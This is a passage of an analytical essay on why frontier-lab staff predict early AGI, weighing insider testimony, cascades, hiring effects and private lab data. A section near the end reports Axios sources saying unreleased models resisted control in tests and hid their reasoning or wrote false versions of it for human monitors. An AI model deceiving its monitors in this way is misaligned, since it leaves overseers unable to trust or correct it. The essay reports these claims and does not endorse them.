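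Other experiments have found that social influence can improve a group's answer. According to *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, which summarises earlier work, it improved both individual estimates and the group's average when everyone had the same number of contacts. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect depends on the group's starting estimates as well as on how far a few people dominate its network. Frontier labs resemble the more dominated networks because they have famous leaders whose forecasts reach every employee, but no experiment has tested these effects on forecasts of AGI dates.

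Lab staff also differ from the Zurich students in ways that could make their predictions more or less accurate. They can exchange arguments and receive new evidence every month, whereas the students saw only numbers. But the students were anonymous, had no boss, and gained nothing by agreeing with one another.

### Testimony from people who are likely to say "soon"

Outsiders mostly hear what insiders say, which may differ from what a neutral person would say given the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, accounts for this by comparing how likely insiders would be to make a statement if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

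Suppose a lab employee would say "AGI is coming soon" with probability 0.9 if that were true and, because of hiring, social pressure or sincere enthusiasm, with probability 0.6 if it were false. An outsider who starts with a 20% estimate that AGI is coming soon, or odds of 1:4, should multiply those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 after hearing the employee. That gives odds of 1.5:4, a probability of about 27%. The statement is evidence, but it raises the outsider's estimate by only about seven points.

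An employee who says AGI is *not* coming soon should change the outsider's estimate much more. The probability that an employee says this is 0.1 if AGI is coming soon and 0.4 if it isn't, so hearing it divides the odds by four and lowers the outsider's probability from 20% to about 6%. When a group strongly favours one answer, a dissenter provides more information than a supporter. This assumes that dissenters have the same access as their colleagues and no special motive, which is often hard to establish.

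Testimony from biased insiders would still be useful if enough of them were independent witnesses. If ten employees each said "soon" with these probabilities, for otherwise unrelated reasons, the outsider's odds would be multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, giving a probability of 94%. If all ten were repeating the same company view, their statements would count as one, and the probability would stay at 27%. An outsider who knew exactly how biased each employee was could therefore still badly overestimate the probability by treating their statements as independent.

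*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people may already be counting the same opinions more than once. People who discuss AGI often report a date without explaining how they arrived at it. Listeners may then treat each date as a new judgement, when all of them come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The number was a guess, but the danger is real, since a community could become more certain simply by hearing its own opinions repeated.

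A commenter on the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen acquaintances said AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who said they had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis. The commenter no longer remembered which ability it was, but recalled that AI reached it about a year later. If the account is accurate, the prediction was correct, but the agreement of a dozen people was roughly as much evidence for it as one person's opinion.

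### When everyone has seen the same strong evidence

Astronomers agree on the date of the next solar eclipse. They all use the same laws of motion and much the same observations, so they would probably share any error. Under the formula, thousands of astronomers count as little more than one independent opinion, but one is enough because each prediction is extremely accurate. The effective number measures how much better a group is than a single member, not how good that member is.

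Insiders could agree because they have seen the same evidence. If a lab's unreleased model did a year of a scientist's work in a week, everyone who saw it would probably predict AGI sooner. They would nearly all agree, and their errors would be highly correlated, but outsiders would still be wise to listen to them.

The same agreement can justify very different conclusions, depending on how the experts reached it. Suppose an outsider and three employees all once gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and each employee now says 50%. If the employees all saw the same convincing result, the outsider should also move to about 50%. If each saw a different, unrelated result that multiplied the odds by four, the outsider should apply all three increases, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 64:4, or 94%. But if one employee misread a chart and the other two adopted her figure, the outsider should stay at 20%.

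Knowing when each employee formed their view would help to separate these cases. Dated notes might show that all three reached 50% before they had met or read one another's forecasts, which would rule out copying. If one changed her forecast first and the others followed after talking to her, the outsider should concentrate on her evidence. If all three changed at once, the reason is harder to identify, because a new training result and a persuasive talk by the chief scientist could happen in the same week. Records of who had seen the result would then be useful, since colleagues who changed their forecasts without seeing it add little to the testimony of those who had.

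Forecasters' reasons matter as much as their dates. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends asking how a person reached a forecast and whose judgement it relies on. But people can be mistaken about this. Another commenter warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. It is more revealing to ask what would change the forecast. If 50 researchers would all abandon a 2030 forecast on learning that METR's time-horizon trend was misleading, they have roughly one piece of evidence between them, however many arguments they list.

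How experts respond to surprises also gives some evidence of why they agree. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that cascades are fragile because they rest on only slightly more evidence than one person has. A modest disappointment, such as one weak model release, could be enough to reverse a cascade about AGI dates, but should barely shift a belief based on years of strong results. However, a group that punishes dissent can also keep its view through bad news, so if insiders hold firm, an outsider can rule out a simple cascade but not social pressure.

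## Sociological explanations of agreement inside labs

Forecasts alone rarely reveal social pressure, so sociologists study how people come to hold their views. They look at whom an organisation hires, what colleagues discuss, and what happens to someone who disagrees. For frontier labs, this evidence comes mostly from interviews, which can show how a shared belief might form but not how much of anyone's timeline social pressure explains.

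### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether colleagues talked about this, and whether to expect an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one until the process no longer requires people.

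Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is a poor estimate of opinion in the field, because the team found some of the 182 people it invited by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through a training programme in AI safety. But people outside the frontier labs shared the worry. Only 11 interviewees were current or former frontier-lab scientists, so at least nine of the 20 were not.

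Lab and academic interviewees disagreed more about how progress would unfold. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided and more sceptical of explosive growth, and several saw major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Interviewees also disagreed about timelines, but the study did not collect probabilities by date, so it cannot show how many years separate the two groups.

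Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a lab researcher expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI. A PhD student who doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas still expected that within one or two years AI would find much more efficient ways to train models. Technical doubts about explosive growth appear in 16 of the transcripts, so at least two of those 16 must be from people with frontier-lab experience.

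One lab researcher based a personal forecast on METR's time horizon at 50% success, which had doubled about every four months since 2024. The researcher assumed for planning purposes that this would continue, and guessed that five more doublings would bring the horizon to 40 hours. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027. Unreleased results may have persuaded the researcher to trust the trend, but an outsider could have made the same calculation from public information.

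With groups this small, chance could produce a noticeable gap between lab researchers and academics. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had called the path clear. If employer made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 12% of the time. Field also worked alone to identify the themes in the transcripts, and the team used an AI model, Claude, to classify interviewees' positions. The quotations are therefore more useful than the counts, particularly where people describe their own workplaces.

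### Off-the-record conversations

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed frontier-lab researchers off the record and attended the industry's parties and conferences. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them had no idea, and many doubted that there would be a lot of jobs left. She found a "quiet consensus" that AI would displace large numbers of workers within a few years.

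The people she interviewed included libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, so a shared political outlook does not explain their agreement. They also had little to gain from impressing a journalist who would not name them. Their answers make it less likely that staff privately dismiss what their companies say in public. But some interviewees were her friends and acquaintances. Mass job losses also would not require AGI, so a researcher could expect AI to replace most junior office workers by 2029 and still expect AGI only in the 2040s.

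### Who joins and who leaves

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform even if the individuals in them don't change. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise his theory as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations hire applicants who resemble their members, and employees who don't fit leave.

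The evidence for this cycle is mixed. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues found that among about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations, those in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. With so many managers, even a slight resemblance would be statistically significant. *Do People Make the Place?* describes a stricter test of people who had job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured.

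Both studies concern personality, but beliefs about AGI could sort people much more strongly than personality does, because a frontier lab offers work on a particular goal. Lab interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs.

Modest differences in who joins and who leaves a lab can produce a majority that expects AGI soon, even if no one changes their mind or learns anything from a private result. If 20% of qualified researchers expect AGI by 2030, and they are three times as likely as the others to join a lab, they will make up 43% of new staff (60 ÷ 140). If 10% of them then leave each year, compared with 20% of their colleagues, they will make up 52% of the remaining group after three years.

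When OpenAI began in 2015, most AI researchers thought its goal was fanciful, so it mainly attracted people who disagreed. Someone who joins in 2026 may only want the salary. If selection explains why lab staff predict early dates for AGI, the first recruits should have differed more from the rest of the field when they joined than recent recruits do. If staff hired for ordinary reasons come to predict dates as early as the founders did, something that happens after hiring must be responsible.

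### What newcomers learn from colleagues

Lab interviewees described workplaces where people discuss advanced AI constantly and with their managers' approval. One said that leaders brought up worries about self-improving AI themselves and "encourage us to think about them". Another said that even colleagues who were not "believers in AGI" joined these discussions, which implies that agreement inside labs is incomplete and that some staff doubt AGI and say so at work.

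Interviewees also said that their colleagues and organisations generally shared their views, which they could know because they discussed the subject. By contrast, about 35% of respondents to a survey of the wider research community, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), were unsure what their peers thought. People can't easily conform to an opinion that no one has stated, so researchers could feel more pressure to conform in a lab where people talk openly about AGI than in a university department where they seldom mention it.

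The same conversations can also transmit knowledge. A third lab interviewee attributed the difference between labs and universities to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Colleagues at labs remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from that time later proved false. A newcomer who hears these stories learns something about how past predictions turned out. But the stories may be selective, because people remember critics' failed objections more easily than their own failed projects.

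Staff who never see research results could help to separate the influence of colleagues from the influence of evidence. If a lab's lawyers and recruiters did not expect early AGI when they joined, but come to expect it as early as the researchers do, they have probably adopted the view from colleagues. This would not show that the researchers had done the same, because lawyers can reasonably defer to the people who train the models.

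Comparisons between countries are a rougher test. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there considered an intelligence explosion years away, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented". If experience with powerful models were enough to produce short timelines, staff at the leading Chinese companies should have them too. The professor's account therefore suggests that local culture explains the difference. But this is one person's impression, Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, has made AGI its stated aim.

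### Shares, careers and goals

Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors, which gives them a reason to over-promise. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into view* that many researchers elsewhere regard company leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin. That incentive could explain what chief executives say in public, but it explains less well what their staff told Sun in private, unless financial interests also change what people sincerely believe.

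*Research Community Perspectives* offers some evidence that people's research goals are related to their beliefs about AI. About 16% of its respondents gave the creation of intelligent technology as a research goal, and they were more likely than others to consider current language models intelligent. The association was weak, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but unlikely to be due to chance. Working in AI does not by itself explain the difference, because respondents who gave AI as their main field were among the most sceptical about current systems. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether having this goal leads people to see current models as intelligent or whether seeing them that way leads people to adopt the goal.

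Belief in near-term AGI may also come before a financial stake in it. Sun lists, among researchers' motives, a wish to avoid joining the "permanent underclass", people whose labour will have no value once machines can do everything. Someone with this fear takes a job at a lab and accumulates shares because they already expect AGI. An outsider who noticed only that large shareholders have short timelines would conclude that the shares had caused the belief.

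Owning shares explains general optimism better than it explains specific dates. An employee with $5 million in company stock has good reason to hope that the company succeeds, but it could succeed by selling programming tools for twenty years without building AGI. Career interests give employees a more direct reason to believe in an early date, because it is easier to justify spending their thirties on what they see as the most important project in history if it will finish soon.

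### What it costs to disagree

Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggests a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She thinks its main effect is to steer young people's careers away from safety research and towards making models more capable.

That stigma falls on caution, which is different from doubt about AGI. Many people called doomers expect AGI very soon and are alarmed for that reason. A lab researcher who predicts AGI in 2060 is unlikely to be called one, though colleagues might question why they joined the lab. The label could therefore make lab staff sound more cheerful than they are without shortening their timelines. It also hasn't silenced them, since many signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

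Contracts can impose heavier penalties for criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to give up most of his family's wealth. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose predicted dates for AGI are among the earliest published.

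His case suggests that the agreements suppressed warnings about safety more than predictions of long timelines. But a promise not to criticise the company would also stop a former employee from saying that its talk of AGI was empty. Ordinary confidentiality rules similarly limit the evidence, since they prevent researchers from describing training runs, whether failed or successful. Outsiders therefore cannot treat the silence of former staff as agreement with the company.

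### Promises that attract resources

Sociologists of technology have long studied how expectations about an invention lead people to act in ways that help produce it. They call such expectations "performative" (Nerlich 2017). Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) argues that promises matter most before a technology has demonstrated its value, when developers still need investment to continue.

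*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies this idea to essays by people leading AGI development. The essays describe a future civilisation and make specific technical claims, partly to make the larger vision seem credible. According to the theory, such promises attract investors, talented staff and public legitimacy, all of which make the promised technology more likely. A lab that announces AGI within five years can raise money for a larger data centre, train a better model in it, and cite that model as evidence that AGI is near.

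A belief sustained in this way may still be accurate. Suppose that AGI by 2032 requires $2 trillion of investment, and that investors will provide it only if they expect AGI by 2032. AGI could then arrive by 2032 only if investors expected it. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, worked similarly. Semiconductor companies planned their research to keep up with the trend, which helped it continue. But if language models lack an ability that AGI requires and nobody knows how to supply it, further investment may only produce larger models with the same defect.

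*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI keep it "perpetually almost-here" and create an illusion of consensus about whether it is feasible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a good example of this illusion. In May 2023, prominent researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" and proposed a series of international measures. He did not mention how deeply experts disagreed about whether AI would transform society at all.

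Dated forecasts can test the claim that AGI is "perpetually almost-here." If forecasters always place AGI five years away, those who said 2027 in 2022 should have said 2031 in 2026. Someone who kept to 2027 throughout, or moved to an earlier year, does not fit that description, wherever their belief came from.

Harro van Lente, a founder of this field, described in 1993 how people can be held to their promises. Funders and users respond to a general promise by setting more specific requirements. They later compare progress with these requirements, and the people who made the promise must then strengthen, qualify or withdraw it. Brown and Michael note that disappointed expectations severely damaged the credibility of some professions and companies, and discuss the fierce disputes over whether clinical biotechnology would deliver what its supporters had promised. A lab that depends on yearly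 fundraising thus has reason to exaggerate, but also to avoid promises that investors will soon see broken.

Expecting AGI can also speed up work on it by encouraging competition. Fisher and Severini trace this idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such great advantages that people would do anything to build them first. Even directors who doubt AGI may spend money on it to keep up with competitors, so a few sincere believers can lead a whole industry to act as if it shared their view.

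### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the accuracy of American nuclear missiles and found that the engineers who produced the accuracy figures trusted them less than the officials who relied on them. The United States tested its missiles over the Pacific but would have fired them over the Arctic in a war, so their accuracy in war was partly a matter of judgement. The engineers knew how uncertain the figures were, while the officials, whose careers depended on the missile programme, had fewer doubts. Opponents of the missiles also had many doubts. Barry Goldwater, who supported bomber aircraft, made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue when he ran for president in 1964.

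In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) generalised this pattern. In his account, uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work, lower among committed users, who are further from it, and higher again among the most distant group, people who are hostile to the technology or prefer an alternative.

| Position | Missiles | AI | Expected doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the knowledge | Guidance engineers | Researchers who train and test models | High |
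| Relies on it and is committed to the programme | Officers and programme managers | Executives, investors and suppliers | Low |
| Opposes the programme or prefers a rival | Supporters of bombers | Critics and researchers with other methods | High |

If the pattern holds in AI, lab executives should be surer about AGI than their researchers, and some statements fit this. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to the labs, went further than most researchers when he wrote that AGI had arrived. A chief scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote confidently about what labs would soon have, while two signatories from Google's research staff wrote about how often progress had surprised them. *Research Community Perspectives* found a similar contrast between AI specialists, who were sceptical about current systems, and people who wanted to create intelligent technology.

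Other executives do not fit this pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, unlike his counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Satya Nadella dismissed companies' AGI announcements after he had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI. The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly saw a clear path ahead, but MacKenzie's engineers did not talk about their missiles that way.

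Grouping people by job title may weaken the comparison between executives and researchers. Dario Amodei did AI research for years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he belongs in two rows of the table. The comparison also needs to measure how certain a forecast is, separately from how early it is. An executive who puts AGI between 2028 and 2031 is more certain than a researcher who puts it between 2027 and 2050, even though the researcher's range starts earlier. A proper test would ask executives and researchers at the same lab for probabilities by date and compare the spread of each person's forecast. Public statements rarely contain enough numbers for this.

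Even if the pattern held, researchers' doubts might not be the best guide to AGI. Myanna Lahsen studied scientists who build climate models and found that they were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because several groups at different sites contributed to each model. The same difficulty arises at frontier labs. An engineer who prepares training data may know little about how the finished model reasons, and a hospital that uses the model every day may discover faults that no one at the lab has noticed.

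### Comparisons with faith and conspiracy theory

Some critics think belief in AGI is closer to myth than to forecasting. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an MIT Technology Review essay, Heaven (2025) argues that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "is not a technology" but a dream. He writes that once people recognise this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking become obvious.

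Religious comparisons are older. Fisher and Severini describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the exponential improvement of computer chips into a law governing the whole history of the universe. Kurzweil calls the singularity, which he expects in the mid-2040s, humanity's "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar extrapolation a century earlier from the doubling rate of coal production. He applied the same reasoning to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

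Adams's mistake is a warning to anyone who extends a trend, including the lab researcher with the METR chart, although that researcher extended the trend by 20 months and Adams extended his by more than a century. Fisher and Severini also distinguish people who consider a transformation by AI inevitable from those who consider it likely and say what it depends on. The comparison with faith is much stronger for the first group. Lab leaders' dated forecasts rarely describe the transformation as inevitable, although some of the language around them does.

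The comparison with conspiracy theories works best for claims that no event could contradict. Sam Altman's statements about the singularity come close, since there is no agreement on what would count as one. The comparison is weaker for the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, because in 22 of the 25 interviews, people discussed milestones or evidence that would change their view. One named a model that could write 10,000 lines of correct code, and another named a model that could judge research ideas in fields it had not been trained on. Many short timelines also depend on narrower forecasts, such as when AI will do most of the work in AI research, and Heaven's description of AGI as a dream has little bearing on those.

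A more general reply is that explaining why people believe something does not test whether it is true. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who explains that sociologists of knowledge ask why people believe a claim and leave aside whether it is true. They do so because people have believed many things that later proved false, so a claim's truth cannot by itself explain why people found it credible. The method also applies to true beliefs, such as astronomers' belief that the Earth orbits the Sun.

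The reply defends the claim that AGI is near, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about insiders' testimony. How much weight that testimony deserves still depends on whether insiders would have held the same view without the evidence. Heaven's critics can accept his account of how the belief spread but reject his conclusion about the technology.

### Sceptics in universities

Every mechanism in this account also affects academics. When a department's believers in near-term AGI leave for the labs, newcomers learn from the remaining colleagues which views are respectable. A professor told Field and colleagues that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", where a person who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Another interviewee, a PhD student, said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

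Academics also have careers to protect. Peer reviewers reward caution, and after decades of broken promises, researchers have learned to distrust large claims. A lab researcher said that people in universities felt they could not discuss such scenarios without losing funding, but this is an outsider's account. In *Research Community Perspectives*, researchers who study technology and society were more likely than others to disagree strongly that language models are intelligent. Their training may help them see through hype, but it may also have attracted people who already distrusted the industry.

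Journalists, who report many of these disputes, can have biases too. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She traces this reflex to the cryptocurrency boom, when reporters saw grand promises mostly fail and fraud spread. She considers it a bias, and her remedy is to ask companies, academics, officials and independent experts about the same claim. Agreement among groups with such different incentives is harder to explain by any one group's culture.

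Fisher and Severini argue that believers and sceptics both rely on assumptions that technical knowledge cannot settle. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress accelerates or levels off. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ largely in temperament, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". Temperament can just as easily underlie a professor's confidence that AGI is distant.

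An outsider should therefore discount predictable scepticism in the same way as predictable enthusiasm. Suppose 95% of professors would doubt AGI by 2030 if it were not coming by then, and 80% would doubt it even if it were. An outsider who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance should lower that only to about 17% after hearing one professor doubt it, but raise it to 50% after hearing one predict it. So the view of the professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work is stronger evidence than the same view from a lab researcher, unless the professor was already planning to join a lab.

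## What insiders can see that outsiders cannot

Professors who doubt that AGI is near may not have seen what lab staff have seen. How much this matters depends on what the labs keep private and for how long. In 2026 a few outsiders gained access to some of this private information, so there is a little evidence on whether seeing it changes people's minds.

### Kinds of private information

Unreleased models are the best-known kind of inside information. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. Staff who used Model 2 had a good idea of what the next public models would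 do, but they had reason to change their predictions of when AGI would arrive only if it was better or worse than they had expected. Outsiders who assumed that every lab has a stronger model than the ones it sells had already allowed for such a model in their own predictions.

Training results are more direct evidence of when AGI might arrive, because forecasts like Amodei's depend on models continuing to improve as developers add computing power. Staff would be the first to know if those gains were shrinking. But training results are clearest for skills that a computer can grade, and steady gains in those skills would not disprove the view of sceptics who think AGI needs other abilities.

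Internal usage data show how much AI speeds up a lab's own research, which matters most to people who expect automated AI research to lead quickly to AGI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in months, but that significant disagreement remains.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the labs, has estimated how much such data would change his forecasts. In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the true figure was probably about 1.55. If he believed that AI helped as much as making everyone work four times as fast, his median forecast for AI that can take over a lab's programming would drop from four years away to about 1.3,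 and his median for AI that matches people at AI research would drop from five years away to about 2.5. One credible internal figure could therefore bring his dates forward by about two and a half years, a large change for him but a small one compared with the twenty-year gap between Hassabis and the LEAP median.

A lab's research plans cover the size of the next training run, the chips on order and the methods it intends to try, which helps staff predict the next year or two. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that at the current pace, riskier new models would arrive "every couple of weeks". Staff can learn little from research plans about whether an untested method will work, and the plans can be delayed.

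### How far ahead insiders see

The time between staff learning a result and the public learning it is a rough measure of insiders' lead. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of AI, and it published the answers that December (Anthropic, 2025). The company also tested Claude against a human researcher on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, and both scores became public that June (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

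Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a more sensitive case. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. The public learned of the private wording in November, after METR had read it.

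| Result | Staff knew | Public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey on AI use | August 2025 | December 2025 | 3–4 months |
| Claude's 51% on choosing research steps | November 2025 | June 2026 | about 7 months |
| Claude's 64% on the same test | April 2026 | June 2026 | about 2 months |
| Private estimate of research speed-up | August 2026 | November 2026 | nearly 3 months |

People can hear about a model before they can use it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations. The public could first use a model of that class on 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

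These delays are probably shorter than average, because results that a lab never publishes have no delay to measure, and all four come from one company. Still, they suggest that insiders learn of published results months before outsiders do. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, someone seven months ahead sees AI complete tasks about 3.4 times as long. But an outsider who extends the public trend by seven months will expect much the same.

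If private results were the main reason for insiders' early dates, outsiders should come to agree as those results are published. In 2025, lab leaders were already giving dates from 2026 to 2029. If these delays are typical, much of what they had seen was public by the time LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, yet the experts' median was 2050. Stricter definitions explain some of the difference. The rest must come from evidence that labs never publish or from the two groups interpreting the same evidence differently.

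### How much of its own research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of AI's role in the company's work, found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue. In September the company reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the company publish this figure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power.

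Anthropic got the 26% by adapting a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which had divided a frontier lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic had its own models do the rating. This is weak evidence, because a model may rate its own work too generously or count helping with a project as leading it. Suppose Claude led 8% of the work, and the rating model recognised 95% of that but also credited Claude with 20% of the work that people led. The reported share would be 0.08 × 95% + 0.92 × 20%, or 26%.

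A constant bias cannot explain the rise, because a rating model that wrongly credited Claude with 20% of people's work would not have produced a share below 1% in February. The rise could still come from a growing bias, since the model has more chances to mistake help for leadership as Claude helps with more projects. Independent people could check this by rating a random sample of the same work, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

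Even an accurate estimate of Claude's share of the work would not show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead and makes it worth trying experiments they would otherwise have skipped. It could be smaller if much of Claude's share is work of little value.

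METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

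Greenblatt's April post makes it possible to translate this into the productivity figure that he said would change his mind. He assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs and two-thirds from better methods. If AI makes staff L times as fast, he estimates that overall progress speeds up by:

⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. That speedup requires L to be about 4, the level at which Greenblatt would have radically shortened his timelines. With the lower estimate of 1.4, L is only about 2. The calculation is rough, because staff already used AI during METR's baseline period and the benchmarks cover only tasks with clear answers.

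Doubling the pace of progress also has a limited effect on distant dates. If an expert who expected AGI in 2050 had assumed steady progress at the old pace, doubling that pace would halve the remaining 24 years and move the date to 2038, still about a decade after Hassabis's. Further acceleration would bring the date closer, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

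Insiders disagree about how to read this evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. In interviews, one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, and Brinsa reports that staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR's own staff disagree too. Thomas Kwa estimated researchers' speed-up from Anthropic's published figures on code output and noted that some colleagues rejected his conclusion. If people with such good access disagree about what is happening now, seeing their private data probably would not compel anyone to accept a particular date for AGI.

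The public version of the August report sounded more cautious than the private one, which counts against the idea that labs always exaggerate. But Anthropic had a reason to stay below an acceleration of two, its threshold for extra concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

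### What employees told Axios

The most dramatic account of unreleased models, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They told the news site Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be safely released. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for human monitors. According to the sources, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

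The article supports the claim that insiders have seen something important, but it does not describe AGI. Mills writes that internal models have yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field. She also reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies, so those researchers' earlier forecasts were not based on knowing the breakthroughs were coming.

Anonymity protects employees who could lose their jobs, but it prevents readers from judging how much the sources knew. Some worked outside the two companies. The two dozen could include people who had only heard about the models from others and never tested them. Like the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the sources chose to speak up, so their number does not show how common the fear is.

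Public events support part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models caused some of the year's worst security incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic contradicted the main claims when responding to them. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. None of this shows when artificial general intelligence will arrive, since a model can be too good at hacking to release safely and still be poor at most office jobs.

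### Outsiders given access

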